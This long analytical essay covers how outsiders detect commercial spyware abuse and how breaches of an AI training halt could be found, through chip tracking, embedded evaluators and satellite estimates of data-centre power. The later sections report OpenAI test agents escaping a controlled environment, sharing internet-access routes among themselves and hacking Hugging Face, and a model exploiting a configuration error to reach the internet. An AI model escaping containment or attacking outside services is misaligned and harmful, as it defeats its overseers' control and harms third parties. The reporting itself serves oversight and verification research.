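The most direct assessment of governments is in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). The Accord is a coalition of technology companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, whose products spyware vendors attack. It cites a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament, which found little evidence that any supporter of the Pall Mall Code had changed its handling of intrusion tools. The study also found spyware companies or their infrastructure still present in seven supporting countries. Their presence is a poor measure of compliance, because the Code does not ban vendors and anyone can rent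 a server in a supporting country such as Germany. The lack of evidence of change is more relevant, but the study came only about a year after the Code, and supporters don't have to publish records that would show a change.

Exposure also seems to have hurt vendors. When Citizen Lab gives Apple a captured attack, Apple's fix protects every phone that installs it, and the vendor has to find or buy another flaw. In the month of the US listing, Moody's lowered NSO's credit rating and warned that the company might default on its debt. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. After WhatsApp's warnings, Paragon lost its Italian contracts in 2025, although the company and Italy disagreed about who had ended them.

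NSO's chief executive testified in 2025 that the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Yet it spent about $59 million on research and development in 2024, so it was still paying to develop new attacks.

These losses are hard to weigh against the continuing infections. A new infection shows that exposure did not deter one operator. If another government decided against buying Pegasus because of the scandal, investigators would have no infected phone to find, and there would probably be no public record of the decision. The known infections are therefore a biased sample that makes deterrence look weaker than it is. They do rule out the stronger claim that a listing or a lawsuit stops a vendor's products from being used.

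Official action is slow, which probably weakens any deterrent. The table shows the delay between the first public evidence of the conduct and an official decision.

| Case | First public evidence | Decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Coat devices in Syria | October 2011 | Penalty on distributor, April 2013 | 1 year 6 months |
| Predator in Greece | December 2021 | Convictions, under appeal, February 2026 | 4 years 2 months |
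| FinSpy in Turkey | May 2018 | Charges, May 2023 | 5 years |
| Abuse of Pegasus | August 2016 | US listing of NSO, November 2021 | 5 years 3 months |
| Pegasus attacks through WhatsApp | May 2019 | Ruling on liability, December 2024 | 5 years 7 months |

A vendor can earn a great deal in five years, and its staff and code can move elsewhere when it fails. When the FinFisher charges became public, current versions of FinSpy were still turning up in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023). Another company bought Hacking Team in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding Memento's spyware, Dante, while investigating attacks in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was his company's and blamed a government customer for using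 an outdated version.

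## Estimating how much spyware use goes undetected

Researchers can name most of the countries that have probably bought commercial spyware, but only a small fraction of the people those countries' agencies have used it against. To estimate either share, they need a total that doesn't come from their own investigations, and the several that exist count different things.

### How many buyers are known

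The broadest count comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In April 2023 it said more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. By April 2026 the British figure was about 100, SC Media UK reported. New governments may have started buying spyware, or British analysts may have learned of older purchases. Outsiders can't tell which because the NCSC has not named the countries.

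The nearest public equivalent is an inventory by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. According to SMEX (2025), a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa, the inventory lists 74 governments that bought spyware or related technology between 2011 and 2023, 44 of them autocratic. SMEX followed Carnegie's approach in its own regional survey, which drew on news reports, court documents, leaks and company records.

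Carnegie's count of 74 governments is about nine-tenths of the British NCSC's total for the same year, which suggests that most buyers appear in the public record. The true share is probably lower. Carnegie's inventory also includes tools for extracting data from phones that police already hold, so some of its governments may not have bought spyware, and some countries may be on only one of the lists. The two counts are also not independent, because the NCSC used academic and open sources alongside classified intelligence, and its analysts had probably read much of the same material as Carnegie's.

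Neither total measures how much governments use spyware. A government that bought one licence and let it lapse counts the same as one that attacks hundreds of phones a year. Annabel W writes in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* that her NCSC team had to consider both who has access to a capability and what they do with it. Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* gives a lower figure of 49 governments suspected of having spyware or data-extraction tools, but it comes from an annual survey of only about 70 countries.

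Other totals count companies or customers. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, catalogued 49 vendors, along with several hundred related companies, investors and individuals. Such a catalogue can't include vendors that nobody has noticed, and nobody had noticed Robco before November 2026. NSO Group stated in 2021 that it had 60 customers in 40 countries. Citizen Lab's 2018 survey had found 36 apparent Pegasus operators, which would be 60% of NSO's customers if the number of customers had not changed. NSO did not name its customers, so nobody could check whether they matched the operators. Years of litigation have added little. NSO's lawyer told the court in the WhatsApp case that the evidence named at least eight customers but identified only three at the hearing, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

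### How many targets are known

WhatsApp came closest to a full count of targets, though only for attacks with one vendor's spyware through its app in the spring of 2019. It could see the attacks on its own servers and counted about 1,400 targets. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that more than 100 of them, or about 7%, were activists, journalists or other members of civil society. The share could be higher, because somebody had to work out who each target was and may have missed activists or journalists among the other 1,300. But if investigators had relied only on members of civil society to come forward, they might have found just one target in 14.

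A court exhibit published in April 2025 gave the locations of 1,223 of these people, in 51 countries. Mexico had 456 and India 100, according to The Wire. NSO's lawyer hinted that the countries listed were also NSO's customers, since Pegasus "was licensed for territories". But Citizen Lab's 2018 survey suggested that one customer may hold a licence for several countries, so the list doesn't reliably identify customers.

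The only estimate for the whole market is a rough one from Britain's NCSC. In 2023 it judged that irresponsible users of spyware were almost certainly targeting thousands of people every year, according to The Independent. Insurance Journal (2023) applies the same figure to a wider industry that includes hackers for hire. "Thousands" should mean at least 2,000 people a year. The Catalan investigation, one of the largest ever published, identified at least 65 targets over several years, which is about 3% of that one-year minimum.

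Contracts don't show the number of targets either. SMEX describes a leaked 2022 Intellexa offer that priced ten simultaneous infections, with a 12-month warranty, at €8 million. An operator that moved to ten new phones every month could infect 120 in a year.

### Estimating a total from two searches

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and see how many of those fish carry a mark. If 40% do, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. This method, capture-recapture, also works for two lists of spyware cases. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, with m cases on both lists, the estimated total is:

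N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The following figures are invented, because no two laboratories have published lists of people targeted with the same vendor's spyware that outsiders could match name by name. Suppose 100 people in a country have infected phones. One laboratory finds 40 of them and another finds 30, with 12 people on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, the correct total. Together the laboratories have found 58 people and missed 42. With numbers this small, chance alone would give the estimate a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130.

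Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. In spyware research it usually does, because Citizen Lab, Amnesty and Access Now refer people to one another and share indicators. Suppose 100 people were targeted and the first laboratory found 40 of them. The second laboratory has 30 cases, of which 15 came from the first and 15 it found by itself, including six the first also knew about. The overlap is 21, so the formula gives a total of about 57 (40 × 30 ÷ 21). The laboratories have found 49 people between them, so they would conclude that they had missed eight when they had missed 51.

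The estimate can be too low even if the laboratories never communicate with each other. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people know an activist who can put them in touch with a laboratory and the other 50 don't. Both laboratories draw on the first 50, and if they find 40 and 30 of them independently, about 24 people will appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 50, which includes only the people the laboratories could reach and omits the other 50.

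Other errors make the estimate too high. This happens if two groups divide the work by country to avoid duplication, because their lists will then hardly overlap. It also happens when both groups withhold a target's name and nobody realises that two anonymous cases are the same person.

Real data allow a crude test for countries. Citizen Lab's 2018 survey located suspected Pegasus infections by probing DNS caches, while WhatsApp located targets from its own records, so the methods were unrelated. The seven countries with the most targets in the court exhibit were Mexico, India, Bahrain, Morocco, Pakistan, Indonesia and Israel. All except Indonesia were among the 45 countries in Citizen Lab's survey. The formula gives 45 × 7 / 6, or about 53 countries, barely more than the 51 in the exhibit. This is probably too low, because countries with many infections are easier to find by any method.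 Spain, where WhatsApp recorded fewer targets, was also missing from the 2018 survey.

### The Kouloglou case

As a member of the European Parliament, the Greek journalist Stelios Kouloglou sat on its inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware from March 2022 to July 2023, so he had more reason than most people to suspect an attack. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) found with high confidence that an operator had infected his iPhone with Pegasus during the inquiry.

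The first infection they found dates from 21 October 2022, when Kouloglou was in hospital for surgery. His phone looked up an unfamiliar email account through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, and two minutes later a Pegasus process used mobile data. At the time, members of the inquiry were exchanging drafts of their first report, largely by text message and email. An operator infected the phone again on 6 and 7 March 2023, while the final report was being drafted.

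Apple had warned Kouloglou on 2 March, four days before the second infection. His phone was running iOS 15.5, and Apple had already fixed the flaw in later versions, so he might have prevented the attack if he had seen the warning and updated the phone. Apple warned him again in August 2023 and April 2024, but he told Citizen Lab that he did not recall receiving any of the warnings. He contacted Citizen Lab in May 2026, after a lawyer referred him (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU lawmaker who investigated spyware abuse was hacked with Pegasus*). Citizen Lab published its findings on 3 July.

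Investigators have not named the customer. The same email account appears in earlier attacks on Russian and Belarusian-speaking exiles in Europe, and Scott-Railton and colleagues believe that each such account belonged to one operator. They found no sign that the customer was the Greek government, and they don't know whether the same operator carried out the second infection.

Kouloglou's delay of three years and eight months is long, but other cases have also taken years to become public.

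| Target | First known attack | Made public | Delay | What led to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giuseppe Caccia, Italy | December 2024 | March 2025 | 3 months | WhatsApp warning |
| Elena Yoncheva, Bulgarian MEP | October 2023 | February 2024 | 4 months | European Parliament's IT service |
| Student activist, Serbia | December 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months | Apple warning |
| Diana Riba, Catalan MEP | October 2019 | April 2022 | 2 years 6 months | Citizen Lab's Catalan investigation |
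| Stelios Kouloglou, Greek MEP | October 2022 | July 2026 | 3 years 8 months | Referral by a lawyer |

Five cases are too few for a meaningful average delay, and any average would be too short because the table leaves out infections that nobody has found. The number of known cases for a recent year is therefore provisional. A count of 2022's Pegasus infections made at the end of that year would have missed Kouloglou's and any others discovered later.

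### Why investigators miss cases

A threat notification helps only if the recipient notices it, understands it and knows whom to call. The twelve people in Serbia who contacted SHARE after Apple's warnings in August 2026 had a local organisation that spoke their language and worked with foreign laboratories. Many of the other countries where Apple sent warnings that month have no such organisation. SMEX reports that public evidence links every state in West Asia and North Africa to spyware except Mauritania, Somalia and Western Sahara. Those three may have no spyware, or few people may have looked for it there.

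Investigators also depend heavily on Apple, Meta and Google for leads. If none of the three detects an attack, nobody may think to examine the phone. If two laboratories both begin with people whom Apple has warned, they will tend to find the same cases and miss the same ones, so capture-recapture will tend to give too low a total. Server scans can also provide leads, but they have gaps too, as Italy's absence from the Paragon map showed.

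Many targets are people civil society groups seldom meet. A police force may use spyware only against suspected drug traffickers, who are unlikely to ask Amnesty to examine their phones. A minister or an executive may go to a government agency or a private security firm, which has little reason to publish what it finds. British officials warned in 2026 that the market had expanded beyond its traditional targets, according to SC Media UK. If so, a larger share of attacks will fall on people outside the networks investigators know best.

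Some states can build their own hacking tools. These tools are not commercial spyware, so they do not belong in the totals above, but they do the same harm to targets. Forensic indicators for Pegasus or Predator will not detect them. A country could therefore stop buying from vendors, have its own engineers build the tools, and disappear from the public record without hacking fewer people.

An examination that finds one infection on a phone may miss others. Scott-Railton and colleagues note that Kouloglou's phone may have had other infections that left no surviving trace. Counts of infections are therefore less complete than counts of infected people.

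### Pressure on investigators

Investigators have become targets themselves. The Associated Press reported in early 2019 that men using false identities had approached two Citizen Lab researchers, John Scott-Railton and Bahr Abdul Razzak, and questioned them about their work on NSO. Scott-Railton agreed to a second meeting at a New York hotel, where AP journalists confronted the man he was meeting. NSO denied any involvement. Both researchers later worked on the Kouloglou investigation.

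Spyware can also expose an investigator's witnesses. Thanasis Koukakis, the Greek journalist whose phone had been infected with Predator, visited Kouloglou in hospital on the day Kouloglou's phone was first infected with Pegasus. The operator could have listened to their conversation through that phone's microphone. A potential witness who hears about such a case may decide that contacting an inquiry is too dangerous.

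Lawsuits take time and money even when they fail. In the WhatsApp case, NSO tried to obtain Citizen Lab's records about the 2019 attacks, but the judge refused in 2024. In August 2022 Grigoris Dimitriadis, who had resigned from the Greek prime minister's office over the surveillance scandal, sued journalists who had reported on it, including Koukakis. An Athens court dismissed the claim two years later.

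Money is also short. The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 cut off grants that many digital rights groups had relied on. SMEX needed support from Access Now and another organisation for its regional survey. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord cites forecasts that the market for hired hacking will triple by 2033. If it does and the laboratories stay the same size, they will probably find a smaller share of cases.

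These pressures vary by country. Contacting a foreign laboratory is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Italy, and governments can close local groups more easily where courts are weak. The public record is therefore likely to be least complete in some of the countries where abuse is worst. Ranking countries by known cases can even reverse the true order, because a fairly open country with active journalists may produce more findings than a dictatorship that infects more phones.

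### Exposure as a check and as a measure

Freedom House argues that governments rely on civil society and academic research to expose abuse. Officials must know who supplied a product and who bought it before they can impose sanctions, refuse visas or change export controls. The origin of the European Parliament's inquiry supports this view. Parliament set it up in March 2022 because the Pegasus Project and other reporting had revealed that European governments were spying on journalists and politicians. No licensing authority or intelligence oversight body had made those cases public.

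Outside exposure isn't the only check that works. WhatsApp discovered the 2019 attacks itself, and Italy's parliamentary committee confirmed facts that Citizen Lab could not have established from phones and servers. But the committee was responding to a scandal that began when WhatsApp warned the targets and they decided to speak publicly. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a response. Scott-Railton said that the European Parliament's recommendations had largely been disregarded, according to Outlook India's *EU Lawmaker Probing Pegasus Was Secretly Targeted by Pegasus*. Amnesty International USA's *Europe* (2026) called the lack of action "painful".

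Forensic investigations find only some of the abuse, which matters most when people use known cases to judge trends or compare governments. A rise in findings may mean that operators are attacking more people or that more people are having their phones examined. A government with no known victims may have used its spyware lawfully, hidden it well, or attacked people who never sought help. Investigations can establish that abuse occurred and give a minimum number of cases, but they can't confirm that a government is keeping its promises on spyware.

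Routine screening could produce an actual infection rate. The European Parliament already offers its members and staff optional checks for spyware. Scott-Railton and colleagues recommend that it screen many more devices and publish each year how many it examined and how many showed signs of infection. If, to use invented figures, it screened 200 of its 720 members at random and found traces on four phones, that would suggest about 14 infected phones among all members, or about 24 if the examination detects only 60% of infections. Screening volunteers would give a less reliable estimate, because members who suspect an attack are more likely to ask for a check. Kouloglou's former colleagues on the inquiry have a more immediate reason to be screened. Scott-Railton believes that more members of parliament are probably compromised without knowing it, and the traces on their phones may not last.

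## What a breach of an AI training halt would leave for outsiders to find

Most forensic findings about spyware began with a target who let investigators examine a phone or computer. A developer that trained an AI system during a halt would use its own or rented computers. The training would harm no identifiable person while it ran, and the records would stay with the developer. The chances of detecting the breach depend on what the halt forbids and which parts of the work outsiders can see.

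### A halt with numerical limits

One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement that the United States and China would lead. The agreement measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. States would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need state approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission.

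The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would rule out training an equally capable model from scratch by the same methods, though people could keep using existing models.

A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

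An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve half that. At this rate, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A thousand chips would reach 10^24 in 23 days. A violator would therefore need far more hardware than the agreement lets anyone hold unmonitored, but might need it for less than a month.

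The chip rule matters more to outsiders than the FLOP limit, because a run's total FLOP is recorded in the developer's logs, which outsiders can't read. A thousand H100s in an undeclared building would violate the agreement whatever they were computing, much as the mere presence of Blue Coat's devices in Syria pointed to a broken embargo. For declared facilities, outsiders would have to rely on the inspectors.

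Developers also improve their algorithms, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2030 could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A researcher who broke that rule might leave evidence only on a laptop. No government backs the proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

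### The voluntary pauses of 2026

The pauses that AI companies have made were shorter and much vaguer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training in response. The pause applied to reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and only to the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run while "smaller-scale training and evaluations" continued, according to a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI later said that it restarted the large run on 28 August.

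According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also paused the run because of early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

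OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates that statement to 23 October. By then, training had been running again for three weeks, and neither report mentions anyone outside the company noticing.

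Outsiders could confirm very little about these pauses. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, so the stated reason for the first pause was real. But outsiders had only OpenAI's word on whether its RL runs had stopped, how long they had stopped for, and whether its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even someone with full access to the company's computers would have struggled to show a breach, because "smaller-scale" sets no numerical limit. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

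### What the embedded evaluators have received

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made the same pledge, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

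METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Evaluators with that kind of data could probably say a good deal about whether a company had halted a large run.

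Their readers would be in a weaker position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't publish, which is the information that would show whether a halt was real.

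METR's access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version called it "plausible" that the speed-up was more than a factor of 2. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

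OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

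METR's assignment comes closest to what checking a halt would require. METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour. But it could study one run thoroughly without learning whether OpenAI had started another. To confirm a halt, METR would need a complete account of the company's chips and what each had been used for. None of the four assignments, as OpenAI describes them, includes that.

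The conditions also limit what assessors can learn by chance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

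*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because evaluators who need permission to talk to most employees don't have the access an employee has.

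At the start of December 2026, METR had broad access at Anthropic, and OpenAI's pilots were only weeks old. OpenAI announced the pilots more than six weeks after it resumed training, so they could not have confirmed either of its pauses at the time. The assessors might be able to reconstruct the pauses from old logs, but nobody has announced plans to do this.

### From chips to a finished model

Outsiders would have several chances to notice a forbidden training run, because it needs equipment, a site and people before it starts and produces a model at the end. The table covers the case where the developer is trying to hide the run.

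| Stage | Who outside the developer could see it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Manufacturers, distributors, customs officers | Capacity to train; a breach only if the rules limit who may hold chips |
| Preparing a building | Builders, planning officials, neighbours, users of satellite images | A likely data centre |
| Drawing power | Electricity suppliers, grid operators | Heavy use of the site, seldom its purpose |
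| Hiring staff | Recruiters, former colleagues, rival companies | A project and perhaps its aim |
| The training run | A cloud company, if the developer rents the chips | A breach, if the records give the total FLOP |
| The finished model | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | The model's size and perhaps its ancestry |
| Using the model | Customers, and victims of any attack | What the model can do |

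The stages of a breach that most people can see are also the easiest to explain innocently, because developers need the same chips, buildings and electricity to run existing models for customers, which the draft agreement would allow. The training run itself is the best proof, but if it happens on a developer's own hardware, only the developer's staff or someone who broke into its systems would see it. Satellite images and power records can help locate a site, but an investigator would still have to find out what the chips inside were doing.

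Scher and colleagues rely heavily on the first stage. A few companies make the advanced chips, frontier training needs thousands of them, and governments could track new ones from the factory. Chips that buyers already own are harder to find. Under the proposal, intelligence agencies and police would locate them using sales records, mandatory reports, public sources and surprise inspections. A campaign group could do some of this work, but it can't force a distributor to hand over a customer list.

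A training halt would have no obvious equivalent of Apple and WhatsApp, whose warnings started many of the spyware investigations. Chip makers and cloud companies hold useful records, but they might be reluctant to report a breach because the developer is their customer and a halt would already be costing them sales. A rival developer that had stopped its own training would have a strong motive to report a breach, but also a motive to make false accusations, so investigators would need evidence they could check without trusting the rival.

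The finished model might seem easier to judge, since its makers have to use it for something. For a conventional language model, engineers estimate the computing power used in its main phase of training with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. If a company publishes a model with 70 billion parameters, anyone who downloads it can count N. If the company trained it on one trillion tokens, C is about 4 × 10^23, which is below the limit. With 15 trillion tokens, C is about 6 × 10^24, six times the limit. The file doesn't record D, so outsiders would have to infer it from the model's performance, but better data or methods can also improve performance. The formula also leaves out later reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI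 paused.

A violator also need not publish anything. The evidence of faster progress at Anthropic in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* depends on models the company had not released. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed. A company could likewise use a forbidden model internally to write code or design experiments, and customers would never see it.

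### The Hugging Face intrusion

Outsiders could still discover a secret model if it harmed somebody. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how this might happen. The victim reported the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible.

The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. According to a timeline from OpenAI, they found ways to reach the internet and shared them on a message board they had improvised on an internal server. By 4 July their activity had caused the server to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one of the routes to the internet, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. The tests then resumed. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI concedes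 in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI had the servers, the logs and a security team that had already noticed a problem, but the public learned of the attack from another company that had no access to them. If an inspector had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked anyone, the company might have answered no in good faith. The repair also destroyed evidence, as an iPhone update can, without any intent to hide it.

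But Hugging Face's evidence concerned what an intruder had done on its systems. It could not have shown how much computing power had gone into the intruder's model, or whether OpenAI was training another one that week. Testing an existing model might be legal during a training halt. Hugging Face would also have had nothing to report if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

Attacks that do reach outsiders may go unnoticed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Tribune reports. Some may have already noticed it, but others presumably learned of it only because OpenAI searched its own records. In November, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case goes ahead, it may force OpenAI to produce internal records,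 as WhatsApp's lawsuit forced NSO Group to do. The public could learn more about the company's training from those records than from Hugging Face's logs, but probably not for years.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In the Pangu case, outsiders examined a finished model for signs of how its developer had made it. The Chinese technology company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE in mid-2025 and said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. In July, a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had started from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model its competitor Alibaba had already released.

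HonestAGI compared the two models' weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. It measured how widely certain weights varied within each layer of a model, which gave it a short series of numbers for each model. It then calculated the correlation between the two series, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly. Further training changes the individual weights, but HonestAGI argued that it leaves this pattern of variation largely intact, so the pattern can serve as a fingerprint. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while comparisons of similar models usually don't exceed 0.7, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025).

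Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it called common practice, and said it had followed the licences. Critics of the test objected that it also gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying. This objection is serious because a model of this size has only a few dozen layers, so each series is short. Two teams that choose similar designs and training methods may therefore produce similar patterns independently. To answer the objection, HonestAGI would have needed to run the test on many pairs of models with known histories and report how often it wrongly found a match.

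Then a person claiming to work at Huawei published an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The author alleged that one team had repeatedly taken competitors' models, first Qwen and later DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as its own. Colleagues had supposedly tried to remove traces of Qwen, partly by training the model on "dirty data". The author also wrote that another team had trained two large models from scratch on Huawei's chips. The account matches HonestAGI's result, but it appeared after that result was public, so a forger could have written it to fit. Nobody has publicly confirmed who the author is.

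Huawei was accused of doing less training than it claimed, whereas investigators during a halt would be looking for a developer that had done more. The same kind of test could still help if a developer insisted that a new model was only a lightly modified version of an old one. A poor match between the two models' weights would suggest that the developer had trained the new one from scratch. But a developer could also break the limit by training an old model much further. The weights might then still match well, and the test would wrongly support the developer's explanation.

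HonestAGI could make its comparison only because Huawei and Alibaba had published their models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers see only the models' answers. A developer that had broken a halt would have even less reason to publish its weights.

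## Looking for undeclared AI computing from outside

The chips used to train an AI model need a building, electricity and cooling, and outsiders can often see all three. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has used such evidence since November 2025 to publish estimates of the size of the world's largest AI data centres. It looks for lawful sites, many of them announced by their owners, so its record shows how well outsiders can do when hardly anyone is trying to mislead them.

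### Estimating a site's power from its cooling

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. When the researchers know only the rough location, they search satellite images of the area. For example, they had read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site already identified in Indiana. Rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and large cooling units outside the walls distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

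The cooling units are the best guide to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch's researchers count the units, count and measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate the site's IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers themselves:

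IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water circulation capacity, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

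The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server. They seldom know which chips are inside, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. This makes the chip count less certain than the power estimate.

Permits and public announcements help outsiders estimate a data centre's power capacity. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. TechSpot reported that Epoch also used permits for gas turbines when it estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio drew about 691 MW. Grid operators announce large new customers, and some companies publish a site's capacity or even its number of chips. Epoch's six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate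 site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

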